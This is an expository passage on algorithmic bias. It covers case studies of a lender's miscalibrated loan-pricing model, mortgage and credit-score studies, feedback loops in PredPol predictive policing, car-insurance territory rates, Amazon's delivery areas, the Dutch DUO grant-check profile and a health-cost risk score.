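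Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men were better at turning down expensive offers, which would leave the lender with only its cheaper loans to them. To test this, Coots and colleagues took a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They used each applicant's risk score, loan amount and APR to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The gaps in profit remained in this estimate.

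This check is weaker than the one for risk aversion. Only about 15% of approved applicants accepted an offer, and those who declined may differ from the borrowers whose repayments the researchers could observe. The acceptance rates give little sign that Black applicants were choosier, since 16.4% of them accepted, compared with 13.4% of white applicants. Men accepted less often than women (13.8% compared with 15.4%), so shopping around is harder to rule out as a partial explanation for the gender gap.

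A lender might also charge more to people who seem willing to pay more. The profit test would detect this as well, and Coots and colleagues think it should. US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms and accept only differences in creditworthiness as one.

### What the model got wrong

The lender withheld its risk model, so the researchers used a substitute. Its predictions matched the actual default rates of white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly underestimated the default risk for Black borrowers. They were accurate for men but slightly overestimated the risk for women.

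A second check used the lender's actual APRs instead of the substitute model. APRs should rise with the lender's estimate of risk, so borrowers with the same APR should default about equally often, whatever their race or gender. But at the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. The lender's real model therefore probably made the same errors as the substitute. Outside regulators could easily repeat this check, because loan records usually include both the APR and any default.

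A model without data on gender gives the same score to everyone with the same file. If the men among them default more often than the women, the lender still charges both the same rate, and part of the women's interest pays for the men's defaults.

This lender's inputs apparently did not reveal enough about race and gender for the model to correct for such differences by itself. Coots and colleagues could not identify the missing information, but they suggest that people with similar finances may differ in whether relatives or friends can help them when money is short.

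### A correction that the law forbids

The researchers then trained a second model that also received each person's estimated race and gender. Its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. They estimated that if a lender switched to this model, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Average APRs would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men but barely change for the other groups, so women would gain mainly through approvals.

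The second model was hardly better at ranking people by risk. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the model without race and gender, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that judged its models by AUC alone would have no reason to look for the problem.

Regulation B, part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), forbids US creditors to consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", so lenders may not use a model that takes either as an input. They cannot justify using sex by arguing that it makes the model more accurate, although Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS partly for that reason in *State v. Loomis*.

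A loan-pricing model that ignores race and gender charges some groups more than their risk warrants, which could amount to disparate impact, but a lender that corrects the error by taking race or gender into account commits disparate treatment. The new federal credit rule drops disparate impact, which weakens the case for making any correction.

The ban on using gender can hurt the women it is meant to protect. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* makes the same argument about online consumer lending. The audit found the opposite for race, since Black applicants would get fewer loans and pay more for them if the model used their race.

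A lender could lawfully look for new inputs that close the gap, but nobody knows which ones would work. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) found that income, an obvious candidate, explained only 20% of the racial gap in repayment among people with the same credit score. The study linked credit records to tax and census data for more than 25 million people and used more than a decade of income data, including earnings after the score date.

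### How far the audit's results extend

The audit covers only one lender. The platform had to estimate borrowers' race and gender from their names and addresses, using BISG for race, and it could not estimate race for 15% of borrowers or gender for 17%. Coots and colleagues expect errors in these estimates to make gaps look smaller than they are, but the North Carolina insurance data showed that errors in estimated race can also make a gap look larger.

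The test also covers prices but not refusals, so a lender could turn away half of its minority applicants at random, offer the rest fair terms and still pass. In addition, borrowers repaid these three-year loans during the pandemic. If it affected some groups' finances more than others', it could have caused part of the gap in returns, and the lender could not have foreseen that in 2019.

However, evidence from other lenders suggests that the result is not a fluke. Gies College of Business (2025) reports a study that found credit scores were miscalibrated to women's disadvantage. According to Coots and colleagues, that study looked at subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records.

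Bakker and colleagues found the same racial pattern in ordinary credit scores. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of white people. By this measure, the scores understated Black borrowers' risk.

But the same scores look biased against Black people when people with the same outcome are compared. Among people who did not fall behind on payments in the next four years, Black people's scores were on average 71 points lower than white people's. Among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, the gap in 2012 was still about 13 points.

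As in the COMPAS dispute, correcting one of these gaps would leave the other in place or widen it, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any imperfect score when base rates differ between groups. A Black borrower who always pays on time has good reason to feel the score is unfair, even though the average Black borrower with that score is riskier than the average white one.

### Two views of mortgage lending

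In mortgages, by contrast, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than white borrowers with equivalent risk. They estimated the total cost at more than $450 million a year. Robert Bartlett also worked on the audit of the online lender, and both studies apply the legal rule that only creditworthiness can justify a difference in price.

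The study looked at mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and mortgages turned into securities by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies. These institutions bear most of the loss if the borrower defaults, so the borrower's risk should have little effect on what the lender charges beyond the institution's own fees.

The guarantees may explain why the two studies disagree about Black borrowers. The online lender set its prices by estimating risk, and it underestimated the risk for Black borrowers. A mortgage lender with a guarantee has much less to lose from such an error, so differences in its prices are more likely to reflect local competition or how much borrowers shop around.

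Bartlett and colleagues found that online lenders did not remove the gap in mortgage prices. Disparities at these lenders were similar to those at other lenders on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on some FHA loans.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) argue in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* that comparing interest rates alone is misleading, because borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a $200,000 mortgage at 5%, or at 4.75% for an extra $2,000 up front. If white borrowers choose the second offer more often, they will have lower rates on average even though everyone had the same choice.

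Bhutta and Hizmo's data included points and fees as well as interest rates. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but less in points, and the two differences offset each other. Lenders seemed to offer minority and white borrowers the same combinations of rates and points. Bhutta and Hizmo suggest that some borrowers may have chosen the higher rate because they had less cash. Their study covered only FHA loans, so it does not show whether points also explain the rate gap on other mortgages.

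A larger study, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), examined refusals, which the profit test cannot assess. It used confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points using unrounded rates.

Most lenders first run an application through an automated underwriting system, which recommends whether to approve it without using race or neighbourhood. Lenders can overrule the recommendation. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap fell to 4.3 points. Among those who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loan sizes, it fell to 2 points. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points after similar adjustments.

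Even the remaining 2 points may overstate unequal treatment, because the data did not cover everything that lenders consider, such as an applicant's cash reserves. Among the 100 largest lenders, those with the loosest standards for white applicants had gaps close to zero, while stricter lenders had larger gaps. This pattern would make sense if Black applicants more often fell short on the unrecorded requirements.

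These results are compatible with the audit of the online lender because the two studies define discrimination differently. Bhutta and colleagues tested only for disparate treatment, meaning whether lenders treated Black and white applicants with identical files differently. The online lender would pass that test because its software never received anyone's race, yet it mispriced loans by race and gender.

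### Thin files and noisy scores

Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the gap in refusals to differences in risk, which they measure partly by credit scores. Black applicants' scores averaged more than 40 points lower than white applicants'. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, question how well those scores measure risk.

Researchers used credit records for 50 million people to measure how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. To include people whose applications lenders had refused, they checked whether those people later fell behind on other debts, such as a credit card or a car loan. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

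About half of each gap came from the contents of applicants' credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a serious past default, which makes the score less informative about their future repayment.

A short credit history hurts reliable applicants most, because a lender with little evidence about someone has to rely more on the average for similar people. Suppose that average is a 15% risk of default, and an applicant's own record suggests 5%. If the record is long enough for the lender to give it 80% of the weight, the estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7%. If the record is short and gets only 40%, the estimate is 11%, and a lender with a 10% threshold refuses the loan.

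Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for minority and other applicants, and gave minority applicants more weight in a shared model, but the gap in accuracy between the two groups barely changed. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when lenders replaced traditional models for predicting default with machine learning.

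This is consistent with the audit, in which adding race and gender corrected the errors by changing the average risk that the model assigned to each group. The addition barely improved the model's ranking of individuals, as the nearly identical AUCs show, because a lender cannot tell from an applicant's race which Black applicants with thin files will repay.

Blattner and Nelson showed with simulations that noise can also produce miscalibration without any prejudice in the model. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another will default. A crude score rates 70% of those who will repay as "good", but also 30% of those who will default, and these error rates are the same in both groups. Of the people rated good, 4.5% will default in the first group and 9.7% in the second. A lender that charges everyone rated good the same interest will undercharge the second group on average. Yet 30% of the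 people in that group who will repay get a bad rating.

Blattner and Nelson built a model of how mortgage lenders decide to estimate the effect of noise in credit scores. They estimated that if scores were as precise for minority and low-income applicants as for everyone else, the gaps in approval rates would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it already made economic sense to accept. Lenders cannot get that precision from current credit files, and each refusal denies the applicant a loan that could have added to their file.

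## Location as an input: policing, insurance, delivery and student grants

Location can produce bias in two ways. It can stand in for race and income, because people of different races and incomes often live apart. It can also determine where an organisation collects its next data. For example, police officers can find crime only in the places they patrol, so a model trained on their records may send them back to the same streets. Lenders' records have a similar gap, because lenders never learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

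The policing software PredPol was a learned model. Car insurers use tables of rates by area, which they derive largely from past claims. Amazon has said that its same-day delivery areas result from a few business criteria, and the Dutch student-finance agency used a short points table that people had written.

### How segregation turns an address into a proxy

Suppose a city has two districts of 10,000 people each, and 30% of its residents are Black. A risk score adds ten points for anyone living in the eastern district. If both districts are 30% Black, the rule adds an average of five points for Black residents and for everyone else. If the eastern district is 55% Black and the western one 5%, it adds an average of 9.2 points for Black residents and 3.2 for everyone else. The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where people live.

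In American cities, lenders and governments helped to create that pattern. Between 1935 and 1940 a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps that graded neighbourhoods for lending and coloured the lowest grade red. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* describes the 1940 map of Chicago, which marked East Garfield Park as "hazardous" and "threatened with negro encroachment". Redlining, or denying loans and other services to such areas, discouraged investment there. The city built an expressway and low-income housing nearby, white residents left, and the neighbourhood became mostly minority in the 1950s and 1960s. A company that uses the neighbourhood's ZIP code today is using the result of those decisions.

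Svea Ekonomi used a Finnish man's rural address to calculate his credit score, and Rotterdam included neighbourhood in its welfare-fraud model.

### How patrols change the records

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10 incidents a day. Residents report 1 in each district, and officers find 4 more wherever they patrol, so the police record 5 incidents a day in the patrolled district and 1 in the other. North starts with 11 recorded incidents and South with 10, and the police always patrol the district with the higher total.

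| | North | South | North's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After day 1 | 16 | 11 | 59% |
| After day 5 | 36 | 15 | 71% |
| After day 10 | 61 | 20 | 75% |

Each district had 100 incidents in those ten days. If South had started with 11 records and North with 10, South would have finished with 61. An analyst who checked the forecasts against police records would think they were working well, since most recorded crime was in North. If the police had counted only residents' reports, the totals would have been 21 in North and 20 in South.

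Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in drug-crime records from the police in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on those records for every day of 2011 and noted which parts of the city it would have flagged for patrols. They estimated where drug crime really happened by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents.

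Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

Lum and Isaac then added feedback by increasing the recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and including the extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and those for other places kept growing. Since the 20% was an assumption, this shows how the loop works but not how strong it would be in a real police force.

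Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the reply of PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, that the company left drug crimes out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police. She argued that records of other crimes are uneven too, since some communities report more to the police than others.

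Both points have merit. The loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims usually report themselves, than for drug possession, which officers mostly have to find. But it disappears only if patrols have no effect on what gets recorded.

### A model of the loop and a proposed correction

In the example above, every patrol goes to the district with more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a less extreme policy with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol its district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

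Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of red and black balls, and let *r* and *s* be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. The probability that the next added ball is red is

*ar* / (*ar* + *bs*)

The new records therefore depend on where patrols go as well as on crime. If the urn holds 60 red and 40 black balls and the districts have equal crime rates, on average 60% of new balls will be red, so the new data seem to confirm the old imbalance. Ensign and colleagues showed that in this case the long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start.

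If two districts' crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, a proportional policy would send that district only about 52% of patrols.

The correction discards some records of the crimes that officers find. Suppose officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, and find 900 crimes in A and 100 in B. The crime rates are equal, since A had nine times as many patrols. If the police drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, they keep 90 from each. Crimes that residents report do not need this correction, because in the model those reports do not depend on patrols.

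Ensign and colleagues tested this correction with estimates for the two Oakland districts that had the most drug-crime records. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn model assigned it every patrol without the correction, but close to the right share with it. Filtering the data in the same way also brought PredPol's own algorithm close to the right split on average, though its forecasts still varied a lot. Residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it.

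The correction assumes that discovered and reported crimes both reflect the true crime rate, an assumption Ensign and colleagues call generous. If officers on patrol are quicker to make arrests in one district, dropping crime records in proportion to patrols will not fix the data. A police force also needs records of where its officers went. When reporters later asked PredPol's customers for those records, almost none provided them.

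### PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed PredPol from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks, and the company released it in 2011. The software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet. In each box, it estimates the crime rate at time *t* as

*μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

*μ* is the box's normal rate, and the sum runs over past crimes at times *tᵢ*. Each crime is expected to set off *θ* more, and *ω* determines how fast that effect fades. Suppose *μ* is 0.01 burglaries a day, *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1. One burglary then triples the forecast to 0.03, and half the increase is gone after a week. The software estimates these values from past records, so it is a small learned model.

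The policing software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company said that leaving out race made civil rights violations impossible, but the same argument fails in lending when other inputs reveal race.

Outsiders could not test this claim on real forecasts until the news site Gizmodo found millions of them on an unprotected server. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, analysed them with Gizmodo. After excluding forecasts for foreign customers, private firms and short periods of use, the reporters had 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

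They counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents. They then compared each jurisdiction's whole population with the residents of the 5% of block groups that had the most forecasts and the 5% that had the fewest. The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where a demographic group's share of residents was higher in these block groups than in the jurisdiction overall.

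| Group | In the most-targeted areas | In the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Households earning less than $45,000 were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. In Salisbury, Maryland, Black people made up about 26% of residents in the median block group but 51% in the most-targeted ones. Many neighbourhoods with few suggested patrols went years without a crime forecast, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

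This was a tendency with many exceptions. The median correlation between a block group's forecasts and its Black population was 0.16, and the median for its white population was −0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for car parks and shops in richer, whiter areas.

Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so averages could also hide differences within a block group. The reporters checked 46 majority-white block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010. In 36 of them, forecasts fell most often on the blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents.

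MacDonald called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said that one Texas department had created too many shifts, which duplicated forecasts, and that the files included test forecasts for departments that had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed forecasts from outside each department's period of use. They kept the duplicates because the department had received them.

His main defence was that the software had no information about residents, and that some areas received more forecasts because people there were "reporting crimes at a higher rate". The audit cannot rule this out because it compared forecasts with population, not crime. If a poor neighbourhood has more burglaries, its residents may want more patrols. But federal surveys have found that Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely than white and richer ones to call the police, so a model based on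 reports could exaggerate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods.

A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the company's software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the change because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

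He also said the company told customers not to forecast drug crimes. But The Markup found nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey, so the Oakland simulation was closer to real use than the company had suggested in its reply.

### What the forecasts did, and how often they were right

A forecast affects residents only if officers act on it. Eleven departments gave The Markup arrest records, which showed no strong link between forecasts and arrests. The areas targeted most had more arrests per head, but that could have been true before departments started using the software.

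*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, provides better evidence about arrests, from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol. The map was randomly chosen to come from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and officers were not told which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested were similar on algorithm days and analyst days.

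Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm, rather than the analysts, chose the locations. But the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Even if the results are accurate, the trial tests only whether the algorithm was worse than the analysts, who worked for the same police force. If both relied on records with the same bias, the comparison would not reveal it.

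Success rates were harder to measure, because a patrol might prevent the predicted crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) avoided this problem by using data from Plainfield, New Jersey, where officers had visited only 129 of 23,760 forecast locations. It excluded those 129 and compared the other 23,631 forecasts with crime reports. A forecast counted as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the box during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below 0.5% overall and 0.1% for burglary.

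Plainfield received about 80 forecasts a day but never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in a day during the period, so many forecasts had to fail. A low success rate also does not prove that the software did worse than an officer's guess, since robberies are rare on any one city block during a given shift. In Los Angeles, earlier results from the same trial suggested that the algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did. But a department that pays for 80 daily forecasts and sees almost all of them fail has little reason to send officers in response. Captain David Guarino said Plainfield rarely used the software, if at all, and later dropped it.

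PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In October 2023, The Markup reported that the company would shut down at the end of that year. SoundThinking, a larger police-technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it already owned another forecasting product, HunchLab, acquired in 2018, so predictive policing continued after PredPol.

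### Car insurance prices and claims

American car insurers usually charge by territory, so the same driver can pay more in one part of a city than in another. Insurers say this is because accidents cost more in some places. In 2017, ProPublica and Consumer Reports tested this explanation against the claims insurers had paid. They asked every state for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided it.

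ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares each insurer's quotes in mostly minority ZIP codes with its quotes in other ZIP codes where claims cost about the same. To get the average claim cost per car in each ZIP code, the reporters divided the liability claims paid by all insurers by the number of insured cars. They collected quotes for one invented driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and changed only her address.

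| State | Companies analysed | Companies charging at least 10% more in minority ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 34 | 33 |
| Missouri | 25 | 21 |
| Texas | 18 | 9 |
| California | 21 | 8 |

In Illinois the gap appeared at every level of risk, but in the other three states it appeared only in the ZIP codes with the costliest claims.

In Chicago, insurers paid about $172 a year per car in liability claims in the mostly minority neighbourhood of East Garfield Park and $216 in mostly white Lake View. Yet Geico quoted the invented driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View, which is $2.38 and $1.56 for each dollar of average claims.

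Much of the Illinois gap lies between Chicago and the rest of the state. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in minority ZIP codes across Illinois but slightly less in those within Chicago. A 1972 law, passed after Black residents protested against higher rates in their neighbourhoods, requires insurers to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. Many insurers now charge everyone in Chicago a lot relative to claims. Since the city contains a third of the state's minority neighbourhoods, a uniform price there can still leave minority drivers paying more than equally risky drivers elsewhere.

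The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, replied that insurers do not collect data on race. This rules out using race directly but not using an address as a proxy for it. California's insurance department made a stronger objection, saying the comparison was flawed because one insurer's claims in a ZIP code can differ a lot from the average of all insurers.

ProPublica could check this against an insurer's own losses only for Nationwide, which had disclosed them in California. Those losses had a correlation of 0.43 with the state's figures, which supports the department's point that averages are a rough guide. But when the reporters used Nationwide's losses, the gap at one of its subsidiaries grew from 14% to 21%. Other insurers might have private data that justify their prices, but it would be a surprising coincidence if such data explained higher prices in minority areas at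 33 of 34 Illinois companies.

Car insurers start from a base rate for the area and adjust it for the driver's age, record and other factors. This method is closer to a points table than to a large learned model. In California, some companies also use K-means clustering, which groups similar items without being given a target to predict. They use it to combine ZIP codes that have too few customers for a reliable estimate. Those areas are often rural and tend to be whiter, and ProPublica found that insurers frequently assigned them less risk than the state's claims data suggested.

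In 2026, Xin and colleagues found that insurance premiums in North Carolina were higher on average for Black voters. Their adjustments did not include accident costs, which could explain part of the difference.

### Amazon's same-day delivery areas

In November 2015, the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper noticed that Amazon's free same-day delivery did not reach the South Side of Chicago. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) explains how they tested whether this was part of a pattern. Amazon's website let customers look up only one ZIP code at a time, so the journalists copied the full list from the page's source code and compared the delivery areas with census data on race. Bloomberg published the results in April 2016.

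In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to figures from the analysis quoted in MIT Technology Review (2016). In Boston, Amazon served the ZIP codes on every side of Roxbury but left out Roxbury itself, where about 59% of residents were Black (Fortune, 2016). An Amazon executive called Roxbury an "anomaly".

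Amazon said it had chosen areas by the number of Prime members, the distance to its warehouses and the availability of delivery companies. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had considered race, according to GeekWire. The criteria, as Amazon described them, were ordinary business ones, and nothing published about the case shows that a machine-learning model chose the areas.

The criteria could still have produced a feedback loop like the one in policing. Suppose 20% of households in one area and 10% in another are members, and Amazon offers same-day delivery only where the share is above 15%. The faster service gives people in the first area more reason to join, while those in the second get less for the same fee. The gap in membership may be wider at the next review. Distance to a warehouse explains less in Roxbury's case, since Amazon already delivered to the areas around it.

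Within weeks of Bloomberg's report, Amazon promised to offer same-day delivery in every ZIP code of the 27 cities that had the service, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016). The company could fix the problem quickly because it controlled the delivery map and did not have to retrain a model.

In December 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued Amazon over deliveries to two ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, with about 48,000 Prime members. The office's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* alleges that Amazon stopped using its own delivery trucks there in June 2022 without telling customers. The share of packages that arrived there within two days allegedly fell from more than 72% in 2021 to about 25% in 2023, while the citywide share rose above 74%.

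ABC News' *Lawsuit* describes the two ZIP codes as predominantly Black. It quotes Amazon's reply that the company made the change only to protect drivers after attacks on them, and that claims of discrimination or deception are false. The lawsuit relies on consumer-protection law. The attorney general accepted that Amazon may change its routes for safety but argued that it must tell customers who pay for fast delivery.

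### Distance from home in Dutch student-grant checks

In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get a grant about €200 a month larger than students who live at home. The student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether recipients lived where they had registered. From 2010 to 2023, it decided whom to check first based on the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address.

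Vocational students scored higher than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than those at research universities. Younger students and those living closer to their parents also scored higher. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), DUO was more likely to pick out an 18-year-old vocational student living around the corner from their parents than a 22-year-old at university on the other side of the country. Staff then decided whether to investigate, which could mean a visit to the student's home.

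The profile was not a learned model. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had developed it with municipalities and welfare investigators before the law on the checks took effect in 2012. In 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the investigative site Investico interviewed 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. The research suggested that students from ethnic minorities were accused more often (DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023)). The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted use of the profile that June and ordered an investigation.

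The consultancy PwC concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains that DUO did not use students' ethnic background, but students with a migration background usually lived closer to their parents. Dijkgraaf apologised on March 1, 2024. In May, Statistics Netherlands supplied data on the origins of the students DUO had checked in five of the years between 2014 and 2022. The minister told parliament that the bias appeared even stronger than the earlier investigation had suggested.

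Distance is at least relevant to the fraud DUO was looking for, since it is easier for students to keep living with their parents if their registered address is nearby. The case for using type of education is weaker. *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, a study by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that advises on algorithms, describes the profile as a whole as effective. But according to later answers to the Tweede Kamer, DUO's own research found too little statistical connection between type of education and misuse of the grant. A points table can be useful overall and still contain a criterion that burdens one group without making the checks much more accurate.

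DUO could not have tested its criteria by counting the cases it caught, because that count depends on how many students it checked in each group. Suppose 10% of students misuse the grant, whether they live near their parents or far away. If DUO checks 400 students who live nearby and 50 who live far away, it will find about 40 cases in the first group and 5 in the second. Students who live nearby would then seem eight times as suspicious, even though both groups misuse the grant at the same rate. Checking some students at random would show that the rates are the same.

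In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO's use of the profile was discriminatory and therefore unlawful (Computable). DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, according to DataGuidance's summary of the decision. It had also never properly evaluated whether the profile worked.

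## Models that predict the wrong thing: health care, tax audits and child protection

The Dutch student-finance agency used doubtful criteria, but it used them to look for the outcome it cared about, misuse of the grant. Other organisations have built accurate models of the wrong outcome. They wanted to find sick patients, unpaid tax or children in danger, but their files contained only related measures, such as medical bills or court orders. Arrests are a similar proxy for crime, and some recruitment software uses past hiring decisions as a proxy for merit.

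If the stand-in understates the real problem more for one group than for another, even a model that predicts the stand-in perfectly will rank people unfairly. Accuracy checks do not expose this fault because they compare the predictions with the same stand-in.

### Medical bills in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested one of the largest at an academic hospital. They had the model's inputs, target and scores as well as the patients' medical records, a combination that outside auditors rarely get.

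The tool was a machine-learning model that used one year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider it. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015.

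The model's score was well calibrated for its target, cost, among both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit that checked only cost would therefore have passed the model.

Obermeyer and colleagues then found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

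The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients whose care cost the same. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. They had more emergency care and dialysis but less surgery and fewer specialist appointments. Even insured patients may lack transport or time off work, and some may distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. The study could not determine how much each cause contributed.

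Suppose Paul, who is white, and Marcus, who is Black, each have four chronic conditions. Paul sees specialists regularly, and his care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Marcus can rarely leave work for appointments, so his care costs $2,550 per condition, or $10,200. The programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000. A model that predicts both bills exactly selects Paul but not Marcus. If Marcus develops a fifth condition, his bill rises to $12,750 and he gets a place, but by then he is sicker than Paul.

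If a group's care costs *s* per condition, a predicted cost of *c* corresponds to *c*/*s* conditions. A $12,000 prediction corresponds to 4 conditions for patients like Paul and 4.7 for patients like Marcus.

### The same data with other targets

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could reach this often-quoted benchmark in practice, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the model was predicting.

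In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of input, again without race, and changed only the target. They tested each model on patients excluded from training. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
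| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness selected a group with almost twice the share of Black patients as the group selected by the model trained on cost. Its patients accounted for less of the spending but more of the disease, and the programme's purpose was to find disease.

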